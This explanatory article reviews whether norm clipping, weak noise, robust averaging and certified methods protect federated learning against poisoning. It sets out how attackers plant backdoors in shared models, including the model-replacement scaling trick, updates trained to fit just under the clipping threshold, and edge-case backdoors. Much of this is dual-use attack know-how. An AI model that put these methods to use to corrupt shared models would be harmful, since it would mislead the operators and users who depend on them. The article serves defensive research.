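# Do norm clipping and other simple defenses protect federated learning against realistic attackers?

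## How federated training works and what the simple defenses do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or organisations that hold it. A central server sends the current model to participants, called clients, which train it further on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016, mainly with phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, reports that Google uses the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard.

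The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to largely trust what each client sends. With millions of phones taking part, an attacker may control some of them. Since 2019, researchers have disputed how much protection a server needs against such clients and whether a few simple rules are enough.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide each round into five steps.

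1. The server picks a small random subset of the clients that are available. A phone may count as available only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. This usually means stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the model's error on a handful of examples.
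4. Each client sends back its update, which is the difference between the model it ended up with and the model it received. The server combines the updates.
5. The server adds the combined update to the model, and the next round starts with a fresh sample.

A typical phone application draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of one million to ten billion. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

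A model is a list of d numbers, its weights, and d often runs to millions. An update is a list of the same length, so it has a direction and a size. The usual measure of size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, written ‖Δ‖ for an update Δ. With n clients in the round, the standard rule, federated averaging, is:

new model = old model + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. The original version weights each update by the number of examples the client trained on. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defenses, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prefer the equal-weight version above because a malicious client can exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. They also found that published experiments use both versions, which makes some results hard to compare.

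The phone case is called cross-device learning. In cross-silo learning, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals that train a model on their scans without pooling them, and all of them usually take part in every round. This matters for security because a compromised hospital contributes to every version of the model, while a compromised phone may be picked once during training or never.

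### What attackers want and what they control

A backdoor makes a model err on inputs the attacker chose while it works normally on others. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Its other suggestions stay as good as before, so the operator has little to notice. Some backdoors need a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels that the attacker has to add to a picture. The restaurant backdoor works on what people ordinarily type, without an added trigger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind semantic and gives the example of an image classifier that labels cars with racing stripes as birds.

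Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A company might use it to make the next-word suggestions on a competitor's keyboard slightly worse for everyone. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) take this threat seriously because a small loss is hard to spot. An operator whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy can't easily tell that it could have reached 85.

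An attacker with either aim can have one of two levels of access. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the client's training data. For example, someone could type the restaurant sentence several hundred times into an unmodified keyboard app, which would then train on it. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the update itself, for instance through malware that bypasses the app's training program and sends the server whatever numbers the attacker chooses.

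Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because a data poisoner can only send updates that training could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, which training follows, is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a model poisoner can replace it with another value. However, breaking into a phone is much harder than feeding it bad data, so a model poisoner will probably control fewer clients.

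### Why plain averaging is exposed

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and one of them is malicious. It has trained a model X that does its normal task well but also contains a backdoor. If it sends the difference between X and the current model w, the server divides that difference by 100, so only about one percent of the change reaches the model. The other 99 clients move the model in other directions, and the backdoor soon fades. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let an attacker try this for a single round, the attack failed to plant the backdoor at all.

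Their alternative, which they named model replacement, undoes the division in advance. The malicious client sends

Δ = (n / η) × (X − w)

and the server's own arithmetic cancels the factor n/η:

new model = w + (X − w) + (η / n) × (sum of the honest updates) = X + (η / n) × (sum of the honest updates)

Late in training the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the last term is close to zero and the server ends up with nearly the attacker's model. If the server weights clients by dataset size, the scaling factor becomes the total number of examples in the round divided by the product of η and the attacker's number of examples. Several malicious clients in one round can split the scaled update between them.

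In the image experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round and moved the model by only a tenth of their average update, so the attacker's scaling factor was 100. One malicious client in one round raised the shared model's backdoor accuracy to almost 100 percent without reducing its accuracy on the ordinary task, and the backdoor wore off only gradually. In a next-word prediction task with about 80,000 simulated users, 8 compromised users were enough for 50 percent backdoor accuracy.

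Plain averaging does not limit how much an attacker can scale up an update. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can multiply a harmful update by something like 10²⁰, and one such update in one round is enough. But scaling makes the malicious update far longer than the honest ones, and the simplest defenses exploit this difference.

### Clipping and weak noise

Norm clipping puts a limit τ, the clipping threshold, on the length of every update:

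clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

Norm clipping scales any update longer than a threshold τ down to length τ, keeping its direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. The server then averages the updates as usual. Measuring the lengths takes one pass through the numbers, so the total computation stays proportional to that of plain averaging.

A server could also discard updates above the threshold τ instead of clipping them. Sun and colleagues point out that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows τ, since that attacker will always stay within it.

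How well clipping works depends on the threshold τ. If τ is too high, malicious updates remain large enough to do harm, and if it is too low, the model learns little from honest clients. Sun and colleagues judged their thresholds against the lengths of honest updates. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes another option, deriving the threshold from the median length of the updates that arrive. As long as most clients in the round are honest, that median falls within the range of honest lengths.

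With weak noise, after clipping, the server also adds a small random number to each coordinate, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a result can reveal about any one participant. That guarantee would require far more noise, but here the noise only has to blur the attacker's contribution. The experiments in *DOPA* (2025), for example, use τ = 1.0 and σ = 0.0015.

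Noise with σ = 0.0015 is small for each weight, but over a model with 2.7 million weights its total length is about 2.5, more than twice that clipping threshold. Because the noise points in a random direction, it moves the model very little along any particular direction. Adding it takes one extra random draw per weight. Papers don't all use the name for the same method. Dao and colleagues use it for a variant that clips the weights of the global model after averaging.

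### Robust averaging

Robust averaging rules replace the average with something that outliers move less, without changing the lengths of the updates. Most need m, the number of malicious clients the server expects in a round.

The coordinate-wise median keeps the middle value among the n updates for each of the d coordinates. The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate, but it drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest.

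Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum repeats this selection on the remaining updates until it has chosen c of them, then averages those. Because n − c must stay above 2m + 2, it can keep up to 37 updates with 50 clients and m = 5.

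| Rule | Server's work per round | Accuracy without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | proportional to d × n | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | proportional to d × n | 86.6% |
| Weak noise | proportional to d × n, plus d random draws | not in the comparison |
| Coordinate-wise median | proportional to d × n log n | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | proportional to d × n log n | 86.6% |
| Krum | proportional to d × n² | 46.9% |
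| Multi-Krum | proportional to d × n² | 86.2% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues report these accuracies for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 1,000 clients whose data differ. Krum does so badly because it uses one client's update per round and discards the rest. The n² in the last two rows comes from comparing every update with every other. With 5,000 clients in a round, that means about 12.5 million comparisons, each across all d coordinates, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that much computation prohibitive in production. As described here, all these rules, including clipping, also require the server to see individual updates, so they can't be used with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

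### The rules on five small updates

Take a model with just two weights and a round with five clients, the last of them malicious.

| Client | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 |
| D | (4, 1) | 4.1 |
| E (malicious) | (−30, 40) | 50 |

The four honest updates average to (4, 2), which is the update the model should get. Clipping with a threshold of 5 shrinks E's update to (−3, 4) and leaves the honest ones unchanged. The coordinate-wise median is (4, 3), taken from the values −30, 3, 4, 4, 5 in the first coordinate and 0, 1, 3, 4, 40 in the second. The trimmed mean with m = 1 drops −30 and 5 from the first coordinate and 0 and 40 from the second, then averages the rest.

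| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2.8, 9.6) | 10.2 |
| Clipping, τ = 5 | (2.6, 2.4) | 1.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (4, 3) | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | (3.67, 2.67) | 0.7 |

All three defenses remove most of the damage. (Krum would keep B or D, which tie with a score of 6, while E scores 4,910.) The ranking depends on the numbers chosen, so it doesn't deserve much weight.

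If the attacker knows the threshold and sends (−3, 4) from the start, all three results stay the same. The defenses remove the advantage E gained from sending a large update, but E can still push the model slightly in a direction it chooses. That push hardly matters in one round, but it might if E repeats it every round.

Dao and colleagues ran a one-round attack with scaled updates against an image model. It succeeded on 99.4 percent of backdoor inputs under plain averaging and on 0.0 percent under clipping. Clipping was much less effective against most of the attackers who sent unscaled poisoned updates over many rounds.

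### Measuring success

Backdoors are usually measured by their attack success rate. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, defines this as the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, leaving out inputs that already belong to that class. Including them would inflate the rate. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor that had failed completely still scored 10 percent because a tenth of the test pictures really were birds. For a backdoor without an added trigger, such as the restaurant one, the rate is the share of the chosen sentences that get the attacker's word.

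The timing of the measurement also matters, because a rate measured while malicious updates keep arriving may fall sharply once they stop. Dao and colleagues therefore report both the average rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the number of rounds afterwards in which the rate stays above 50 percent. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 give no figure for the period after the attack.

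Attack impact, I = A − A*, measures the effect of untargeted poisoning, where A is the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round without an attack and A* is the highest it reaches with one. If a model peaks at 85 percent without an attack and at 80 percent with one, the impact is 5 percentage points. Because A* is a peak, this measure can miss an attack that ruins the model late in training, after it has already reached high accuracy.

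### The claim

The case for simple defenses rests mainly on two studies co-written by Google researchers. Sun and colleagues concluded from a 2019 experiment on handwritten digits that clipping, helped by a little noise, mitigates backdoors without hurting overall performance. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues argued the same for untargeted poisoning in production systems, where they found that clipping protected as well as rules that need more computation. The two groups' combined claim is that, under certain conditions, a server that clips updates, and perhaps adds weak noise, keeps attack success rate and attack impact low with almost no loss of accuracy.

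The first condition is that attackers make up a small share of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic compromised fraction M at no more than 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. For an app with a billion installations, that is still up to a million phones for data poisoning and a hundred thousand for model poisoning. The server must also sample a small share of a large population at random, so that malicious clients turn up rarely and honest ones have time to correct the damage. Finally, the clipping threshold τ must be close to the length of honest updates, because a higher threshold lets a scaled-up update keep much of its effect.

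Cross-silo learning does not meet the sampling condition, since every client takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker is still unlikely to take lasting control of a bank's or hospital's systems, which are professionally maintained and bound by contract, so they leave model poisoning out of their cross-silo tests.

Sun and colleagues wrote that clipping might be a valid defense against the backdoor attacks of the time, but that an attacker might do better by directly constructing the most harmful update that fits under the threshold.

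## What calculation and proof say about a few clipped attackers

Clipping limits the length of every update to τ, however an attacker constructs it, which is enough to calculate how far a few malicious clients can push the model.

Suppose n clients with equal weight take part in a round and m of them are malicious. Their part of the change to the model is

η × (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ) / n

No clipped update is longer than τ, so the length of this sum is at most m × τ, and it reaches that length only if all the malicious updates point the same way. Malicious clients can therefore move the model by at most η × m × τ / n in one round.

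A server that samples uniformly at random picks M × n malicious clients in an average round. If we put that in place of m, n cancels and the limit becomes η × M × τ per round. Over T rounds, the expected total is at most

η × T × M × τ

A server that samples more clients picks malicious ones more often, but it also divides each of their updates by a larger number. This fits an experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who kept 1 percent of clients malicious, varied the number sampled per round, and saw no noticeable effect on the attacks. The exception was model poisoning against plain averaging, where a single malicious update is enough and a larger sample is more likely to include one.

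### A worked example

This example uses 50 clients per round, 500 rounds, τ = 3 and η = 1. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is 1 − (1 − M)⁵⁰.

| Compromised fraction M | Rounds with a malicious client | Expected malicious updates in 500 rounds | Limit on total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 3.3% | 81% | 825 | about 50 |

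Each malicious update moves the model by at most 3/50 = 0.06. With M = 0.1 percent, all the malicious updates in a typical training run together move it by at most 1.5, which is half the length of the longest update the server accepts from one client in one round. Chance doesn't change this limit much. About 3 percent of training runs would include 35 or more malicious updates, and 35 would raise the limit to 2.1.

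The protection here comes from clipping, since sampling alone won't keep attackers out. Even with M = 0.01 percent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one malicious client takes part during the 500 rounds.

Lowering τ reduces the attacker's push in proportion until τ falls below the length of honest updates. The server then shrinks those too, and the attacker's share of the combined update stops falling.

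The calculation also assumes that malicious clients are no more likely to take part than others. But malware could make compromised phones always report that they are available, while honest phones are available only when idle and plugged in. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time, the share of malicious clients rises from 0.1 percent of all clients to about 1 percent of the available ones, and the limit rises from 1.5 to about 15.

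### What the limit leaves out

The sum is calculated as if every push were permanent, but honest clients keep training and may undo some of it. If they removed 1 percent of the accumulated displacement per round, the total for M = 0.1 percent would level off around 0.3, well below 1.5. How much they remove depends on their data. If no honest client has examples like the ones the attacker chose, honest training does not directly correct the backdoor.

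Honest clients could also increase the effect of an attack. Once a malicious update has shifted the model, they train from a slightly different starting point and send different updates. The limit covers only the sum of the malicious updates, not these changes in the honest ones. If the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), gradient descent with small steps never moves two models further apart when they train on the same data. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the gap between the attacked model and the one that training would have produced without an attack can grow.

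The calculation also ignores direction. The weak noise in the earlier example has a length of about 2.5 in every round, more than the attacker's 1.5 over the whole of training, but it does little harm because its direction is random. An attacker can choose the direction and concentrate the change on a few weights. A change of length 1.5 alters each weight by about 0.0009 if it is spread evenly over 2.7 million weights, but by about 0.05 if it is spread over only 1,000. Whether 1.5 is enough to plant a backdoor therefore depends on how far the model is from the nearest version of itself that contains the backdoor.

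### Why a small push may still plant a backdoor

That distance may be short, because many neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that a person might not notice but that makes the model give a wrong answer. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proved that under certain assumptions, a model with adversarial examples also has a backdoored version close by.

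Their Theorem 1 concerns a network whose layers each multiply their input by a weight matrix W and then set negative results to zero. Let D be a set of ordinary inputs and D_edge the inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Assume that for every input in D_edge, some perturbation shorter than ε makes the unmodified model give the attacker's answer. Then the attacker can get that answer without perturbing the input by changing one layer's weights from W to W + C.

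Write x for the values that this layer receives for a given input, and e for the amount by which the perturbation would change x. The attacker needs

C x = 0 for every input in D

C x = W e for every input in D_edge

The first condition leaves the model's answers on ordinary inputs exactly as they were. Under the second, the layer gives the same output for the unperturbed input as it used to give for the adversarial example, so the later layers also produce the attacker's answer. These are linear equations, and if the vectors x are linearly independent, they have infinitely many solutions. The smallest solution satisfies

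‖C‖ ≤ ε × √|D_edge| / ρ

where |D_edge| is the number of backdoor inputs and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the vectors x. It gets close to zero when the layer can barely tell some of the inputs apart. With made-up values of ε = 0.1, 100 backdoor inputs and ρ = 1, a change of length 1 is enough, which is within the limit of 1.5 in the worked example. (Wang and colleagues state the result for the operator norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The steps of their proof give the same bound for the L2 norm that clipping uses, so the comparison is fair.)

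Any C that solves these equations must also have size at least ‖W e‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for every backdoor input x and ordinary input x′, so a backdoor needs a larger change when its inputs closely resemble ordinary ones. This favors what Wang and colleagues call edge-case backdoors, which target rare but natural inputs, such as photos of one airline's planes that the training data does not contain. In their experiments, such backdoors got past clipping.

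The theorem's assumptions are strict. Linear independence requires the layer to receive at least as many values as there are inputs in D and D_edge together. The fully connected layers of the image model that Wang and colleagues attacked receive 512 values, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the construction could preserve the model's answers on only a few hundred of them. The theorem also assumes that no layer can stretch its input, which keeps the perturbation from growing through the network. It covers only the particular inputs in D_edge, so the model might still classify other photos of the same planes correctly.

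More importantly, the theorem proves that C exists, not that an attacker will find it. Local training might not reach C, averaging might dilute it, and honest clients might remove it in later rounds. The theorem also doesn't establish a distance within which the model is safe from backdoors. It gives an upper limit on the change a backdoor needs, so a smaller change could still work even if the server's threshold keeps the total push below that limit.

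Inspecting the finished model isn't a general solution either. Wang and colleagues show that checking whether such a network agrees with a reference function on all possible inputs is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This is a worst-case result, so a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues, less formally, that if a defense that limits outliers accepts any updates at all, it will accept a backdoored update that is close enough to the honest ones. This is true of clipping, because an update shorter than τ passes unchanged, though it may still fail to implant the backdoor. The paper's experiments use 20 clients, so a single malicious client makes M = 5 percent. Under the settings of the worked example, the limit is then 75, fifty times the limit for M = 0.1 percent.

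### Certificates for single predictions

The operator cannot tell from any of this whether the model's answer on a given input is safe. Certified defenses try to prove that an attack up to some size would not have changed that answer.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, built the first general defense with a provable guarantee against backdoors in federated learning. In each round, the server averages the updates, clips the length of the whole model to a limit c and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. This resembles the variant that Dao and colleagues call weak noise and differs from clipping each client's update. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and classifies each input by a vote among them.

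If the copies favor one answer clearly enough, the server can calculate a radius. As long as the attacker's changes to each poisoned training example, such as an added patch of pixels, are shorter than this radius, the vote would have had the same winner without the attack. With c and σ held constant, the formula is

radius² = V × σ² / (2 × L² × A × F)

- V measures how clear the vote is. It equals −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²), where p₁ is a cautious estimate of the winner's share and p₂ of the runner-up's. Shares of 70 and 10 percent give V = 0.32, and shares of 90 and 5 percent give 0.75.
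- L is the most that the gradient can change when a training example changes by one unit.
- A is the strength of the attack. It grows with the number of malicious clients, their weight in the average, their scaling factor, their local training steps and learning rate, and the share of their examples that they poison.
- F accounts for fading. It equals (2Φ(c/σ) − 1)ᵏ, where k is the number of rounds since the attack and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

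In theory, F lets the server tolerate a backdoor of any size if it trains long enough afterwards. With σ = c/2, F shrinks by about 4.5 percent per round, and after 100 rounds the radius is ten times as large. But σ is the noise on each weight. A logistic regression model for 28 × 28 pixel digits has 7,850 weights, so the noise would be 44 times as long as the longest model the server allows. With σ = c/5, the noise would still be about 18 times as long, but F would remain practically 1 after 100 rounds. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues found that the largest radius didn't grow with the number of rounds, which they attribute to numerical precision.

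The proof needs a convex loss so that honest training does not widen the gap an attack opens. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round and that the malicious clients attack only once, all in the same round. Xie and colleagues sketch an extension to attacks at regular intervals. Their closed formula for L covers only logistic regression, and they tested only such models, on digits, handwritten characters and loan records. Phone keyboards, by contrast, train a neural network on small samples of clients, and a compromised phone may attack whenever the server picks it.

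Two measures describe how well a certificate does. The certified rate at a given radius is the share of test inputs whose own radius is at least that large. Certified accuracy counts only those of them that the model also gets right. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) compares CRFL with a newer method of the same type:

| Clients | Method | Accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy |
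|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 4 malicious | CRFL | 70.2% | 93.4% | 67.5% |
| 10, of which 4 malicious | Newer method | 73.4% | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| 20, of which 3 malicious | CRFL | 71.6% | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| 20, of which 3 malicious | Newer method | 76.8% | 99.7% | 76.1% |

The newer method does better in both settings. But a certified rate covers only attacks within its certified radius, so the 99.8 percent does not imply near-complete protection against backdoors in general.

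CRFL's effect on accuracy is easier to judge. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 64.1 percent accuracy for CRFL, against 86.6 percent for both plain averaging and clipping. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), CRFL stopped a strong backdoor when its noise was high enough for the radius to cover the trigger, but accuracy then fell drastically.

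A different method, by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), trains hundreds of separate models on different subsets of clients and takes a vote among them, so a few malicious clients can corrupt only the models whose subsets include them. If each subset had 50 clients and M were 0.1 percent, about 95 percent of the subsets would contain no malicious clients. The method reached 74.2 percent in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, but it requires hundreds of training runs, which would burden both phone owners and the operator.

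### What differential privacy would guarantee

Differential privacy also provides a certificate, because its limit on how much any client can affect the result applies to malicious clients too. In its simplest form, a privacy budget B means that replacing one client changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most eᴮ. For k clients, the factor is at most eᵏᴮ.

Suppose that training produces a model that gives the right answer to some input with probability p₁, and the most likely wrong answer with probability p₂. By replacing k clients, an attacker can lower the first probability to no less than p₁ × e⁻ᵏᴮ and raise the second to no more than p₂ × eᵏᴮ. The right answer therefore stays the likelier one as long as

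k < ln(p₁ / p₂) / (2B)

With p₁ = 90 percent, p₂ = 5 percent and a privacy budget of 1, which counts as strict, k must stay below 1.45, so the guarantee covers only a single malicious client. If an app has a billion installations and M = 0.1 percent, k is a million, and the budget would have to be below about 0.0000014. Weak noise gives no meaningful budget, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

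These probabilities are also averages over many possible training runs, while the operator deploys the model from just one. Xie and colleagues argue that CRFL can use less noise than differential privacy because it certifies individual predictions and doesn't have to hide each client's contribution to the model.

### Theorems on robust averaging with sampling

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues listed the theoretical basis of norm clipping as "Not established". They concluded that providing concrete guarantees for existing defenses remained an open problem when the server samples only a very small share of clients. Most earlier proofs for robust averaging assume the server queries every client in every round and each client takes a single training step.

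Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved a result that covers client sampling and several local steps. Rules such as the median need an honest majority among the updates, and a small sample can lack one by chance. In the extreme case of one client per round, training stays safe only if the server never picks a malicious client. With M = 0.1 percent, the chance of never picking one in 500 rounds is 61 percent.

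The server sets a tolerance m, the number of malicious clients that its rule can handle, at less than half of n. With probability at least p, no round in T will include more than m malicious clients if

n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(m/n, M)

where D(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart the two fractions are. From this, Allouah and colleagues derive two sample sizes. The first is enough for some valid tolerance to exist. The second is enough to bring the remaining error down to the best order of magnitude that theory allows. For 500 rounds and p = 99 percent, their formulas give:

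| Compromised fraction M | Clients per round, first threshold | Clients per round, second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 0.1% | 7 | about 36,600 |
| 0.01% | 6 | about 366,000 |

At realistic values of M, the first threshold is easily met. With 50 clients sampled per round and M = 0.1 percent, the chance of a malicious majority in a round is around 10⁻⁶⁴. The second threshold is far above the 50 to 5,000 devices that a typical phone application samples per round. A smaller sample might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Allouah and colleagues tested much larger compromised fractions. With 30 malicious clients among 150, training on handwritten characters failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

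Even when the condition holds, some error remains however long training lasts. The measure is the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at a perfect solution. It levels off at a value of the order of

(m / n) × (s² / K + h²)

where s² is the random variation in the clients' gradients, K is the number of local training steps, and h² measures how much the honest clients' data differ. More local steps reduce the first term, and in the experiments they did improve accuracy under the stronger attacks. The factor m/n is less favorable than it looks. For 50 clients, 500 rounds and M = 0.1 percent, the condition requires a tolerance of 4, although the average round has only 0.05 malicious clients. The exact binomial probabilities show that 2 would do. That still makes m/n 4 percent, forty times M, because the rule has to cope with the worst round.

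The guarantee concerns untargeted poisoning. A model can have a near-zero gradient on honest clients' data and still contain a backdoor if those data include few of the inputs the attacker chose.

The theorem doesn't cover norm clipping with a fixed threshold either, though Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend that defense for production. The proof requires that when all honest updates in a round are identical, the aggregation rule returns exactly that update. If four honest updates are (4, 3) and a malicious one is (−3, 4), the median is (4, 3), as required. Clipping with τ = 5 leaves all five updates unchanged, because each has norm 5, and averages them to (2.6, 3.2). Any fixed threshold leaves this kind of error, so clipping doesn't meet the requirement.

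Data and Diggavi (2021) had already allowed for sampling and several local steps, but they assumed that malicious clients make up less than a third of the sample in every round, and their error bound grows with the number of local steps. Malinovsky and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee for a method that does use clipping and can tolerate rounds with a malicious majority. However, the method clips the differences between successive gradients and needs occasional rounds in which every client takes part, which a hospital consortium could arrange but an operator with a billion phones could not.

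## Experiments with clipping and weak noise against backdoors

No one can calculate the distance between a real model and its nearest backdoored version, so the case for clipping against backdoors depends on experiments, starting with one by Sun and colleagues in 2019.

### The 2019 experiment

Sun and colleagues used the digits from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. They treated each of 3,383 writers as a client with about 100 images, so the clients' data varied with their handwriting. The server sampled 30 clients per round, and each client trained on its images five times before sending an update. The model was a small network with two convolutional and two dense layers.

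The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s and didn't care how it classified anyone else's. Sun and colleagues chose the writers, labeled their 7s as 1s and gave the images to the malicious clients. They counted each chosen writer as one backdoor task, because everyone's 7s look slightly different. Thirty writers supplied about 300 images.

Honest clients could hold correctly labeled 7s from the same writers, so their training worked directly against the backdoor. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had training pictures with the backdoor feature. It is probably realistic to assume that honest clients have correct examples of a phrase that many people type, but less so for a rare phrase.

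The experiment otherwise favored the attacker, who knew the threshold τ and had ordinary training images from the same distribution as everyone else's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be hard to get in practice. To use the full threshold, a malicious client trained in stages and after each one shrank its total change to a length of at most τ/30. At the end it multiplied the change by 30 to undo the averaging over 30 clients with equal amounts of data. The result was never longer than τ, so clipping left it unchanged.

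The attacker controlled either 113 clients (3.3 percent of the total) or 11 clients (0.33 percent). Sun and colleagues compared two patterns of participation. Under random sampling, 113 malicious clients give an average of one per round, but about 36 percent of rounds have none and 26 percent have two or more. Under fixed-frequency participation, exactly one malicious client appears in every round, or in every tenth round when the attacker controls 11 clients. The two patterns gave similar results. Fixed frequency was slightly more effective for the attacker, and Sun and colleagues used it for the remaining tests.

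The fraction of compromised clients mattered most. Backdoor accuracy dropped once fewer than 1 percent of clients were compromised, both without a defense and with a loose clipping threshold of 10. Even 0.33 percent is well above the 0.1 and 0.01 percent that Shejwalkar and colleagues later called realistic. The lower figure is impossible in a population of 3,383 clients, where a single client is already 0.03 percent.

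The attack also got harder as the number of backdoor tasks rose from 10 to 20, 30 and 50. Sun and colleagues say this is because a model of fixed size has less room to learn many exceptions while still doing its ordinary task, and because honest clients have more correctly labeled examples that counteract the backdoor.

### Why a threshold of 3 was enough

In the main test, one malicious client took part in every round, and the server clipped updates to a norm of 3, 5 or 10. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates had norms below 2, so even the tightest threshold left nearly all of them unchanged, which is why clipping barely reduced accuracy. The malicious client could move the model by at most 0.33 per round at a threshold of 10, 0.17 at 5 and 0.1 at 3.

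Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the backdoor. Sun and colleagues show this result only as curves, but Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, report that backdoor accuracy fell from 89 to 5 percent. With a norm of 5, clipping alone did not stop the attack.

With a threshold of 3, the attacker's push of 0.1 per round could still add up to 50 over 500 rounds, so the limit on the total push can't explain this result. The other 29 clients must have undone much of the push. If they removed a fixed share r of the attacker's displacement in every round, the displacement would settle at about 0.1/r for a threshold of 3 and 0.17/r for a threshold of 5, and the backdoor would need a displacement between those two values. On this account, clipping worked because the honest clients had correctly labeled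 7s and so could keep pulling the model back.

An operator would have had trouble finding the right threshold. Both 3 and 5 are above the length of nearly all honest updates, and neither would noticeably hurt accuracy, so an operator who didn't know the attack couldn't tell that 5 is too high. A threshold of 2 or less would be safer, though it would clip some honest updates.

### The noise test and the limits of the experiment

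Sun and colleagues also kept the clipping threshold at 5 and added independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Backdoor accuracy fell further than with clipping alone, and ordinary accuracy dropped only slightly. One plausible reason is that noise degrades performance on both tasks in every round, while 29 clients restore the ordinary task and only one client, with a capped update, restores the backdoor.

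It isn't clear how much noise they added. The text gives 0.025 as the variance, but the figure gives it as the standard deviation σ. A variance of 0.025 means σ ≈ 0.158, more than six times the value in the figure. TensorFlow's *Using TFF for Federated Learning Research* describes how to simulate the same attacks and defenses with Google's published code, but doesn't give a noise value.

Sun and colleagues did not test a directly constructed worst-case update or a strategy planned across several rounds, though they thought both might work better. Their result therefore applies to one particular attack that stays within the threshold.

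They also gave evidence that some reasonable values of the threshold and the noise work, but no method for choosing them. They did not test larger models, which may have more spare capacity for a backdoor. Their server sampled from 3,383 clients, although they put a realistic phone population at ten million or more.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) later supported the result for this kind of backdoor. It used the same number of clients, the same sample size and the same confusion of 7s with 1s, but a different network and stronger attacks. Without a defense, one malicious client in every round kept backdoor accuracy above 95 percent. A clipping threshold of 1.0 prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss on the ordinary task. In a second experiment, with 100 clients and an attacker who wanted pictures of green cars classified as birds, a threshold of 5.0 did the same.

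### An earlier test with fifty attackers in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping and noise in 2018, when they tested differential privacy for whole clients, which uses both. They were much less optimistic. Their model predicted the next word in Reddit posts and had 10 million weights. The round had 1,000 participants, to match an earlier study of differentially private word prediction.

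Each malicious client trained a backdoored model without constraint and then scaled its update to fit the threshold exactly. The attacker always knew the threshold because the server sends it to every client in this method. The backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the round's 1,000 participants (5 percent).

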